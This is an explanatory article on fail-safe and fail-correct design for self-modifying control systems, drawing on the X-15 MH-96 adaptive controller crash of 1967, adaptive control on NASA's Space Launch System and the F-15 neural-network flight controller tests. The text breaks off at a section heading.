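# Fail-Safe and Fail-Correct Design for AI Systems That Change Themselves

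## What fail-safe and fail-correct mean

A fail-safe system is a machine or program that goes into a harmless state when it detects a fault in itself, abandoning its task if necessary. A fail-correct system responds to a detected fault by changing itself to remove or compensate for the fault, and continues working. In an AI system, the change is usually to its code or its parameters, the numbers set during training, and happens while people are using the system. A lasting change of this kind is called self-modification.

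Both ideas predate modern AI. Lifts that stop when the cable breaks date from the nineteenth century, and aircraft with self-adjusting controls flew in the 1960s. Since then, the range of things a machine can change about itself has grown from a few settings in a flight controller to the whole program of a software agent. Anyone who builds or regulates such a system has to decide when it may repair its own faults and when it has to stop.

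### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because a machine can have a fault for years without failing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the three terms, and later writers at NASA and in the car industry have drawn on its definitions. A fault is the underlying defect. An error is the wrong internal state that the defect produces. A failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system.

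If a home thermostat's sensor drifts and reads three degrees low, the drift is the fault. The error is the incorrect stored temperature, 17 degrees when the room is at 20. The failure occurs when the boiler heats a room that is already warm. In July, when the boiler is off, the same fault produces the same error but no failure. Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never affect a system's external behavior.

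Fault-handling designs try to stop an error from becoming a failure. They depend on a monitor, the component that decides whether the system is behaving acceptably, to detect the error in time. No monitor detects every error. A monitor's quality is usually measured by its "coverage", which Avizienis and colleagues define as the probability that a technique works, given that the fault or error has occurred. Butler (2008) warns in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the subject, that engineers use "coverage" in several incompatible senses, so "chance of detection" is the safer phrase.

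The other basic term is the safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk here combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be, and a safe state can carry some risk as long as it is below the level that people accept. The standard example is a train at rest. The term applies to the train rather than the computer that drives it, so if the computer crashes without losing any data while the train is still moving, the train is not in a safe state.

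### Four responses to a fault

A machine that has detected a fault can stop. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) gives the mechanical example of the ratchet that keeps a lift from dropping if its cable breaks. The ratchet needs no power and no diagnosis. Particle accelerators apply the same idea to signals. As *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains, the beam may run only while a permit signal is present, so a cut wire removes the permit and turns off the beam. If the beam instead ran until a signal ordered it to stop, a cut wire would block that signal and the beam would keep running.

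A machine can also keep working in a degraded form after a fault. For example, many car engines have a "limp-home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

Spare parts allow a third response, which is to mask the fault. When the mains supply fails, a hospital's generator takes over and the wall sockets deliver the same voltage as before. In aircraft, several computer processors do the same calculation and the system takes the majority answer or the middle value, so one faulty processor cannot send a wrong result to the controls. Butler points out that spares need logic to manage them and decide which part's output to use, and that logic can be wrong. Most of the problems that appeared in flight tests of one experimental F-16 came from defects in this redundancy management. Avizienis and colleagues note that masking may also conceal a gradual loss of the spares, which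 is why practical designs usually detect and report a fault as well as masking it.

Finally, a machine can correct the fault by changing itself. For example, a case with a magnetic clasp can make a phone's compass inaccurate. The phone compares readings as it turns, works out new correction values and uses them from then on. The phone is still using the same compass with different settings, not a spare, and if the new settings are bad, it will keep pointing the wrong way.

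Real systems use these responses in sequence. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an AI audit catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes a device that loses the sensor data showing its surroundings. The device can briefly fill the gap from its recent picture of the scene. If the data do not come back, it has to give up the task and hand control to its user.

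### Where the terms are settled and where they are not

Safety engineers have not fully agreed on what "fail-safe" means. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the main automotive standards as of 2021 and about twenty publications that offered definitions. ISO 26262, the central standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, defines "fault" and "failure" but none of the "fail-" terms. Some authors expected a fail-operational system to keep operating normally, while others expected it to keep operating only until it reached a safe place. In nuclear safety, one pair of writers used "fail-safe" for a system designed never to fail, which is nearly the opposite of the usual sense.

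Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy classifies systems by whether there is a fault, whether the system remains in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and, if so, whether it performs at least as well as a fault-free system is expected to. For a particular combination of faults *f*, the system's operability score *o*(*f*) is 1 if it is safe and still working, 0 if it is safe but has stopped working, and −1 otherwise. The two regimes that share a score of 1 are distinguished by performance.

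| Regime | *o*(*f*) | Does the task continue? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | Yes | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Irrelevant, since the system is not safe | Irrelevant |

Their example of electronic steering shows how the labels depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Two motors, A and B, move the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and applies no force, motor A on its own is fail-safe. If motor B can then supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of that force, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A design team can therefore use parts that stop when they fail to build a system that keeps working.

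A label also holds only for particular faults. Stolte and colleagues argue that a single combination of faults that the designers did not cover invalidates a claim about the whole system, so such a claim requires a complete list of possible faults. They call compiling such a list "challenging to say the least" for a car. It is harder for a system that modifies itself, because every modification can introduce faults that are not on the list.

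"Fail-correct" has no settled definition in the standards, and it is not among the terms that Stolte and colleagues collected. Their taxonomy classifies systems by what they still do after a fault, regardless of how they do it. A successful fail-correct system would therefore count as fail-operational, or as fail-degraded if the repair restored only part of its performance.

Whether a system masks a fault or corrects it matters a good deal for safety, because only correction changes the design. When the hospital runs on its generator, it is using equipment that engineers installed and tested, in a condition that somebody foresaw. The phone with new compass settings differs slightly from the one that left the factory, and nobody has tested it with those settings. Butler describes a borderline case called reconfiguration, in which the system removes a faulty component and continues with the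 rest. This changes the system, but only to an arrangement that the designers could examine beforehand, so it is closer to masking.

The software literature blurs this distinction. Avizienis and colleagues list "self-repair" and "self-healing" as synonyms for fault tolerance in general. *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (2020), a survey of programs that fix programs, criticizes the resulting confusion. It describes a kind of self-healing that leaves the faulty program unchanged and only allows time to save valuable data. A system that does this is fail-degraded.

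Avizienis and colleagues' account of maintenance gives the reason for keeping the distinction clear. They count every modification of a system during its working life as maintenance, and they treat maintenance as a development process, open to all the mistakes that developers make. After a correction, engineers should repeat their checks to make sure the repair had no unwanted effects. In ordinary maintenance, an outsider, such as a technician or an engineer sending new software, can check the change before the system goes back to work. A fail-correct system makes the change itself, and often checks it too, in the middle of its task. Engineers have traditionally been suspicious of this approach. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* says that correcting a failure and running on is tempting, but can move the system into an unknown state and create further problems.

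### Machines that cannot simply switch off

That suspicion doesn't settle the matter, because not every machine has a safe state it can reach quickly. Poretschkin and colleagues compare two machines that use AI to recognise their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner that can no longer recognise the room can switch itself off, and the worst likely outcome is that somebody trips over it. A driverless car that loses the same ability at speed can't simply switch off. It may have to slow down gradually and signal a warning to surrounding traffic, which requires some working perception and control.

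Stolte and colleagues observe that nobody can judge whether a state is safe without also considering neighbouring systems. For a car, this means other road users, who may have to adapt when it pulls over. The international technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes a safe state from a "minimal risk condition", the state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot complete a trip. A minimal risk condition is the best state that the vehicle's safety mechanisms can achieve, but it may still be more dangerous than people accept. A driverless car that has stopped in a lane of moving traffic has reached a minimal risk condition, but perhaps not a safe state.

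Stopping can itself do harm, and how much varies enormously between machines. For the vacuum cleaner, the harm is close to zero. An aircraft in flight cannot stop until it has landed. The worse the available safe state, the stronger the case for keeping the system running, whether by degrading its service, masking the fault or correcting it.

### Why a fixed model can wear out

Masking faults with spares keeps the system running in ways that have been tested, and it is usually better than correction for a mechanical part that breaks at random. But an AI model that was accurate at release can become inaccurate because its surroundings have changed, even though nothing inside it has, and this is a reason to choose correction.

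The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the reasons. Training adjusts a model's millions or billions of parameters until its errors on the training data are small. It gives no assurance about inputs outside the range of those data, and that range is hard to define for camera images because every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use "distribution shift". A model also has difficulty recognising when an input falls outside what it has learned, so it may produce a wrong answer without any sign of error. Unfamiliar inputs will eventually occur on an open road or anywhere else that nobody has fully mapped in advance.

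Researchers trained a controller by trial and error to fly a racing drone, and it beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the track was altered slightly, human champions could beat the drone easily, according to the National Academies, because what the controller had learned on the old track did not carry over. No component had broken, and the fault was in the same parameters that had won the earlier race.

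Spares would help little here. A second copy of the controller would have flown the new track just as badly, and three copies would all have voted for the same wrong line. Butler calls a defect that affects every spare at once a "common cause fault", and lists a design flaw in shared software as an example. Avizienis and colleagues conclude that, for persistent design faults, the spares need separate designs. Separately designed models may help against distribution shift, but models trained on similar data are likely to share the same gaps.

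Learning the new track would help. According to the National Academies, the ideal response to a new situation is to take a safe action at once, record the situation, add it to the training data and retrain the model. This is a good basic argument for self-modification, but it doesn't require the machine to do the retraining itself. The maker can collect the recordings, retrain the model in a laboratory, test it and send out a new version. The AI in service then stays fixed between releases, which the US Federal Aviation Administration calls "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. Self-modification in service is justified only if the surroundings change faster than the maker can respond, or if the maker cannot reach the machine. This is true of an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing, but usually not of a system that forecasts a shop's sales.

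### Comparing the harm

The choice between stopping and correcting depends on how a few quantities interact. In this example, two versions of the same machine have the same monitor, but one stops at every alarm while the other repairs itself and continues. The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Faults per hour | 0.001 |
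| *c* | Chance that the monitor detects a fault | 0.9 |
| φ | False alarms per hour | 0.01 |
| *s* | Chance that a stop does harm | 0.01 or 0.001 |
| *r* | Chance that a repair of a real fault works | 0.95 |
| *q* | Chance that an unneeded repair damages a healthy system | 0.01 |
| *w* | Chance that a bad repair does harm | 0.5 |

The monitor raises λ*c* true alarms and φ false alarms in an hour. The machine that stops does so each time, and each stop does harm with chance *s*, so its expected harm per hour is

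(λ*c* + φ)*s*.

In the machine that corrects itself, a true alarm leads to a bad repair with chance 1 − *r*, and a false alarm leads to one with chance *q*. Each bad repair does harm with chance *w*. The expected harm per hour is

(λ*c*(1 − *r*) + φ*q*)*w*.

In both machines, the monitor misses λ(1 − *c*) faults an hour. Neither machine reacts to these faults, so they add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

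With the invented values, real faults cause 0.000045 bad repairs an hour and false alarms cause 0.0001. Half of these do harm, so correcting causes 0.0000725 harms an hour, or about one every 13,800 hours. If one stop in a hundred does harm, stopping causes 0.000109 harms an hour, so correcting is safer. If only one stop in a thousand does harm, stopping causes 0.0000109 harms an hour and is safer by a factor of nearly seven. The two cases differ only in how dangerous it is for the machine to stand still. The two designs break even near *s* = 0.0067, or one harmful stop in 150.

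About 69 per cent of the harm from correcting comes from unneeded repairs. Faults are so rare here that false alarms outnumber true ones by eleven to one, so even a small chance of damaging a healthy system adds up. Raising the success rate of repairs from 95 to 99 per cent reduces the harm by a quarter, to 0.0000545. Making unneeded repairs ten times less likely to do damage, perhaps by trying each one on a copy first, reduces the harm more, to 0.0000275.

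If the monitor raised no false alarms, both designs would become safer, but the one that stops would improve more, and the break-even point would rise from 0.0067 to 0.025. With these numbers, a false alarm is exactly as harmful as a true one for the machine that stops, but less harmful than a true one for the machine that corrects itself.

The formula treats all harms as equally bad, which they seldom are. It also counts each bad repair only once, although bad repairs can accumulate. A bad repair that does no harm today stays in the system, and the next repair starts from there. After a few of them, the fault rate may be higher and the repairs less reliable, and if the monitor is among the parts that changed, the chance of detection may be lower too. A machine that has stopped does not deteriorate in this way. Some definitions that Stolte and colleagues cite require a fail-safe system to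 remain in its safe state until something further happens, such as a reset from outside, which gives a technician the chance to look at it.

Stopping loses the service. The machine in the example stops about once every 92 hours, and eleven times out of twelve nothing is wrong with it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* classes needless stops mainly as a loss of availability, since the protection itself still works. That is fair for an accelerator, because the experiment can wait. But for a patient on a ventilator, losing the service is itself an injury and should be counted in *s*.

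## The X-15's self-adjusting flight controls and the 1967 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane for research at very high speeds and altitudes. A B-52 bomber released it at about 14 kilometres. Its engine then fired, and it coasted as high as 108 kilometres before gliding back down and landing on a runway about twelve minutes after release. NASA and the US military flew three of these aircraft a total of 199 times between 1959 and 1968.

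The third X-15 (X-15-3) had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which adjusted its own settings using measurements of how the aircraft responded. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in flight, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In NASA's review of the crash, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

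### How the MH-96 worked

A tail surface turns an aircraft by pushing against the air. Moving it a few degrees turns an X-15 sharply at high speed in dense air, but does almost nothing near the top of a high flight, where there is almost no air. The controller's gain, which is how strongly it reacts to an error, therefore needs to be different in each condition. With a gain of 0.5, for example, the tail moves half a degree for every degree per second of unwanted rotation. On the other two X-15s, the gain stayed at the value the pilot had selected.

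NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 set the gain automatically. When the pilot moved the stick, a circuit calculated how fast an ideal aircraft would rotate in response. The controller compared this with the measured rotation, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly. With a high gain, even a small difference produced a large correction, so the real aircraft rotated much like the ideal one.

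The gain cannot rise indefinitely, because the actuators that move the tail take time to respond. A correction that arrives late overshoots, and the controller then orders an opposite correction, which overshoots too. Above a certain value, the critical gain, each swing is larger than the last. The MH-96 used the first small oscillations as a sign that the gain was high enough. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 study that rebuilt the controller in software, write the test as

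*y* = |*G*δ| − *k*,

where δ is the controller's output, *G* is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. While *y* was negative, the gain rose. When *y* became positive, the gain fell. By design, then, the controller always worked close to instability.

Because the MH-96 adjusted its own gains, its designers did not have to measure the surrounding air and look up the right gain in a table. They also did not need accurate aerodynamic data, which are hard to get for an aircraft that flies higher and faster than its predecessors. In simulator tests, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even when engineers made the X-15 too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided.

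The MH-96 could also compensate for some of its own faults, which makes it an early, modest example of fail-correct design. Pitch, roll and yaw each had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to make up the difference. NASA counted ten failures in 65 flights, and the pilots noticed one of them.

Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that pilots rated the adaptive and fixed controllers similarly in most phases of flight. In dense air, both systems damped oscillations fast enough that pilots felt no difference. The adaptive MH-96 did better in thin air during re-entry, when its higher gain usually stopped any oscillation before the air thickened. With a fixed gain, the oscillation often persisted, and a pilot who tried to stop it by hand could easily make it worse because its frequency kept changing.

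In NASA's 1971 report, a pilot calls the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" to the other X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, and about equal to them elsewhere. Some of this advantage came from features unrelated to adaptation, such as an autopilot that held the aircraft's attitude. According to Thompson and Welsh, pilots tended to distrust the system at first and came to value it with experience, though some distrusted it again after a bad flight.

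### How the gain could go wrong

In practice the gain was seldom at its critical value. The MH-96 judged how well the tail was working only indirectly, from oscillation in one band of frequencies. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and quick stick movements also produce some signal in that band, and any of them could lower the gain when it should have stayed high. These false alarms usually made the controls a little sluggish at most. Fixed-gain channels running alongside the adaptive ones stopped the gain from falling too far.

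A gain that was too high was more dangerous. A large, slow command could drive the electronics to their maximum output, where the signal could not also carry the small oscillation that the filter was meant to detect. The gain then rose past the critical value, and the tail began to swing. The swings grew until the actuators were moving the tail at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and the oscillation then sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could use their full range of movement and leave none for roll. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

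The fixed-gain channels did not help here because they set only a minimum gain. A link between the two gain computers guarded against excessive gain if a circuit failed, but these incidents did not require a circuit failure. The monitor was working as designed, using a signal that hid the problem.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight almost second by second. Adams was to climb to about 76 kilometres and carry out several experiments, one of which used a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip. Nobody had run the probe on a high-altitude flight, and NASA's managers had not required tests of such equipment under flight conditions. A minute after release, at about 27 kilometres, the probe's motor began to arc, and for nearly three minutes it put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems.

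About twenty seconds later, Adams reported that the warning lights for the flight computer and instruments were on. Flight data in Thompson and Welsh's paper show that the noise also affected the MH-96, repeatedly forcing the gain below the critical value and delaying its return. Low gain could make the tail sluggish. At high altitude, it could also disrupt the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, because the MH-96 switched them on when the gain was high. Barshi and colleagues describe these rockets working only intermittently while Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, and low gain may be why. He banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

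Half a minute after that manoeuvre, Adams reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation. The aircraft reached its peak of about 80 kilometres with its nose some 15 degrees off course. Adams then took manual control of the steering rockets with a second stick. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at that point, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. His main attitude display was in a rarely used mode, and his control movements suggest that he read it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground control had seen its data become erratic and had acknowledged the warning lights, but the flight controller still told him he was in "real good shape".

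Thirty-six seconds later, and eight seconds after the electrical noise stopped, Adams reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at an altitude of about 70 kilometres and nearly five times the speed of sound. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into its self-sustaining oscillation and drove the tail surfaces back and forth between their limits. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, less than five minutes after its release.

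### The dispute over the cause

People who have studied the crash agree that the MH-96 adaptive controller oscillated during the final dive, but they disagree about how much it contributed to the spin and whether a better one would have prevented the crash.

Dydek and colleagues built a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96, with an automatic program in place of the pilot. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of control effectiveness in the right tail surface, beginning 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive while the adaptive gain oscillated. The researchers concluded that the MH-96's method of setting its gain could not handle so large a change in the aircraft.

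They then replaced it with a modern design that adds an adaptive part to a conventional controller, whose gains are computed in advance for ten points along the planned flight. When a control surface reaches its limit, the design calculates how much of the aircraft's error comes from that limit and adapts only to the rest. This deals directly with the MH-96's weakness, because a surface at its limit no longer distorts the adaptation. The design also puts a ceiling on the adaptive settings. With the same 80 per cent loss, the new controller kept the aircraft stable and completed the flight, though the control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

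NASA's investigators, Barshi and colleagues, conclude that electrical arcing in the untested equipment triggered the accident, and that Adams had no reliable control while the arcing lasted. The two main causes they name are that managers had not required tests of the experimental equipment, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot to his control problems and false data. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when signs of malfunction appeared.

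Among the contributing factors, they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and a design that let a controller failure interfere with the pilot's control. They attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the oscillation, and say that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* likewise says that the adaptive system "contributed" to the accident, which began with an electrical anomaly.

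Adams's condition is also disputed. The original accident board suspected that he was prone to disorientation. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and adding a heading display to the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

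The simulation is weak evidence about what caused the spin. Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80 per cent loss, saying only that the electrical disturbance could have caused it. They worked from a transcript of the radio calls because, they said, recorded flight data were not available. Data that Thompson and Welsh had published decades earlier show a different problem, in which the noise lowered the gain, and the pitch gain was broadly representative of all three axes. The simulated loss is also permanent, whereas the real disturbance ended before Adams reported the spin. Finally, the simulation cannot test NASA's explanation because a program steers the aircraft along the planned path, which leaves out pilot errors such as misreading a display or forgetting to disengage a controller.

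The simulation by Dydek and colleagues did not reproduce all of the real events. Its wing-rocking was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin. The oscillation that destroyed the real aircraft began after the spin had ended, so the simulated oscillation arose in different circumstances and perhaps for a different reason. Their description of the actuators gives a limit on how far the tail surfaces could move but not on how fast, although the speed limit is central to NASA's explanation. They also warn that their model probably becomes inaccurate soon after the dive begins.

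The simulation shows that a large, one-sided loss of control could defeat a controller like the MH-96, and that a better design could handle the same loss. It doesn't show that better adaptation made the difference, because the new controller also used more measurements and allowed for how movement in one axis affects the others, and the 2008 paper does not report how the controller's conventional part would have done alone. The paper's claim that with modern controllers every X-15 flight would have ended safely goes well beyond this evidence. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), more carefully describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

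Disengaging the MH-96 was also unsafe in some phases of flight. According to NASA's 1971 report, a successful re-entry from high altitude was unlikely without such assistance. At the peak, switching the controller off completely could have been as dangerous as leaving it on. By the final dive, the controller was shaking the aircraft apart and the balance of risk had shifted toward switching it off, but Adams had only seconds to notice.

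### Bounded adaptation on the Space Launch System

NASA returned to adaptive control for the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries its Artemis missions towards the Moon. The notes to Orr's lecture, *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*, list him as technical lead of the 2014 review of the X-15 accident and as a flight control specialist for the new rocket.

VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a much more limited kind of adaptation than the MH-96's. A conventional controller, with gains that engineers have worked out in advance, steers the rocket. The adaptive part multiplies the controller's commands by a number *k*, which is normally 1. Leaving aside its limits and simplifying one filter, *k* changes according to

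(1/*c*) d*k*/d*t* = *Ae* − *Bv* − (*k* − 1),

where *e* measures how far the rocket's response departs from the expected one, *v* measures rapid oscillation in the steering commands, and *A*, *B* and *c* are constants. A sluggish response raises *k*. Oscillation, which may come from a flexing structure or sloshing fuel, lowers it. The last term pulls *k* back towards 1. If the error term held steady at 0.3 and the oscillation term at 0.1, *k* would settle at 1.2, and the rocket would steer 20 per cent more strongly than its conventional controller alone would make it. When both terms vanish, *k* returns to 1.

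The oscillation term comes from the X-15 and another design of the early 1960s, but here it only lowers the gain. In calm conditions the MH-96 kept raising its gain until oscillation appeared, whereas the new controller returns to settings that engineers have already analysed. Its changes also have hard limits. In the early design, *k* had to stay between 0.5 and 2, which matches a common guideline that a rocket's controller should remain stable if its gain halves or doubles. So if the rocket behaves as its engineers expect, even a badly wrong *k* should not make it unstable.

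That reassurance is weaker when the rocket is *not* behaving as expected, which is when the adaptation is needed. NASA's engineers therefore spent two years on further analysis, including simulations designed to break the controller. On average, the adaptive part allowed about 5 decibels more error in the gain, a factor of nearly 1.8, before the rocket went out of control. In 2013 they also tested the controller on a piloted F/A-18 fighter, which imitated the rocket's slow response on 95 simulated launch trajectories. In some tests they deliberately made a vibration of the aircraft's structure unstable, and the controller suppressed it. However, VanZwieten and colleagues knew of no technique that could prove the stability of the gain-lowering part, which descends from the X-15's system, so they relied on an approximate analysis.

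The controller first flew on a rocket on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, and was active until the main engines shut down. For most of the ascent *k* stayed within 10 per cent of 1. It moved further from 1 in yaw as the boosters burned out, when engineers had expected uneven thrust, and it changed more in roll than they had predicted, probably because of friction in the engine mountings. The flight was good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm when a rocket is working properly, but because nothing went badly wrong, it barely tested whether the adaptive part can save a faulty one.

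*Artemis II* (Howarth and Ling, 2026) reports that the rocket first launched with a crew in April 2026, and NASA (2026) confirms that the four astronauts returned safely. Neither account mentions the adaptive controller, so they don't establish whether it was active with people on board.

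## NASA's F-15 with a neural network that relearned control in flight

The MH-96 could change only how strongly it reacted to errors. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew an F-15 fighter with a controller that could also learn new connections, such as moving the pitch controls whenever the pilot commanded a roll. A damaged aircraft may need such connections. If one half of its tail jams, for example, pulling back on the stick makes it roll as well as pitch up.

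NASA called the project the Intelligent Flight Control System. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that past landings of badly damaged aircraft depended mostly on very skilled and very lucky pilots. They hoped adaptive control would reduce the need for skill and luck. In the project's first phase, software estimated how the aircraft's responses had changed, but the flight controls did not make full use of those estimates in the air, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), a survey of the field. The second phase dropped this diagnosis. Its controller used the difference between the response the pilot wanted and the aircraft's actual response, with no information about which part had broken.

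### How the network learned

As in the MH-96, the pilot's stick movements set the rotation of an ideal aircraft, called the reference model. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the F-15's aerodynamics to calculate the control-surface movements that would produce that rotation. It also corrected the tracking error, the difference between the desired and measured rotation, based on the error's size, duration and rate of change. This is enough for an undamaged or modestly damaged aircraft, but after severe damage the simplified model no longer fits the aircraft, and larger tracking errors remain.

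Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, were there to remove those errors. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe each as essentially a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. The pitch network had seven weights, and its output was

*u* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₇*b*₇,

where each *b* is an input, such as the pitch error or the roll command, and each *w* is its weight. The controller added *u* to the pitch command. A weight on the pitch error therefore had the same effect as raising or lowering an existing gain, while a weight on the roll command created a new link from roll to pitch.

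Eighty times a second, each weight changed by

Δ*w* = −*G*(*eb* + *L*|*e*|*w*)Δ*t*,

where *e* is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error, *G* sets the speed of learning, *L* sets the damping and Δ*t* is 0.0125 seconds. If an error and an input keep occurring together, the product *eb* moves that input's weight in the direction that should cancel the error. With no error, the weight stays where it is. The damping term pulls it back towards zero. Suppose *e* is held at −2 and *b* at 1, with *G* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.1 (invented values). A weight that starts at zero reaches about 0.95 after one second, and however long the error lasts, it never exceeds *b*/*L*, which is 10.

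### Restraints on learning

A network that reacted to every error would also react to sensor noise and ordinary stick movements, so the engineers gave the learning signals dead zones, thresholds below which an error changed nothing. They set these thresholds at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when flying a healthy aircraft moderately aggressively in the simulator. They also capped the size of each weight to limit the influence of a network that had learned something wrong.

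Neither restraint helps if the computer running the network fails. The learning software ran on a single processor. The control laws ran on four redundant channels and, according to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS*, belonged to a stricter class of software. The worst case was a "hardover", in which a faulty command rapidly drives a control surface to one side and holds it there. NASA put safety monitors in the flight-critical computers to guard against this.

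One monitor switched off the network and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude, rotation or acceleration. The monitor was too slow. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated pitch hardover in which the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor did not trip because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit.

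The team added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It placed a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. The window could only move slowly, so a command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then slowed the command, stopped the learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll, the network disengaged. With the limiter in place, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. The limiter still allowed small, quick corrections and the large, slow ones that a lopsided aircraft needs to fly straight.

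### The frozen-stabilator test

The F-15's stabilators, the two moving halves of its horizontal tail, provide most of its pitch and roll control. NASA simulated a fault by freezing the left one at its normal trimmed position, or two or four degrees away from it. With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching force and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

Two test pilots then flew in formation with an F-18 at about 6,100 metres, keeping the wingtips further apart than usual in case the network disengaged unexpectedly. They moved out of position, returned, and tried to keep the F-15's wingtip lined up with a small target area on the F-18's canopy. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, the best of three levels, and a 7 falls in Level 3. They used a second scale,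 from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), to rate pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it swing more.

The ratings below, from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, are for holding position precisely. Where pilot B rated pitch and roll separately, the pitch rating comes first.

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Handling, network off | Handling, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
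|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| Working | B | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
| Frozen at trim | B | 4 | 4 / 7 | 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Frozen 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Frozen 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 / 7 | 2 | 2 / 5 |
| Frozen 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 | 2 / 2 |

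Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found "no consistent improvement" from adaptation. Pitch control generally improved, and in one of pilot A's flights the network reduced the unwanted rolling by about 30 per cent. But pilot B experienced a new roll oscillation in two of the three conditions. Results were also mixed in a harder task, tracking a target aircraft through a 3 g turn. With the stabilator frozen at trim, pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3. With it frozen two degrees from trim, pilot B's rating for staying on target in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6.

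To find the cause of the roll oscillation, the engineers put the weights recorded in flight into a mathematical model and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed roll into the pitch controls. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal again, but also let roll commands disturb pitch more. Strengthening a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.50 solved the problem with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change by itself because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors were too small to leave the dead zone, which was meant to prevent harmful learning.

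### Two learners at the controls

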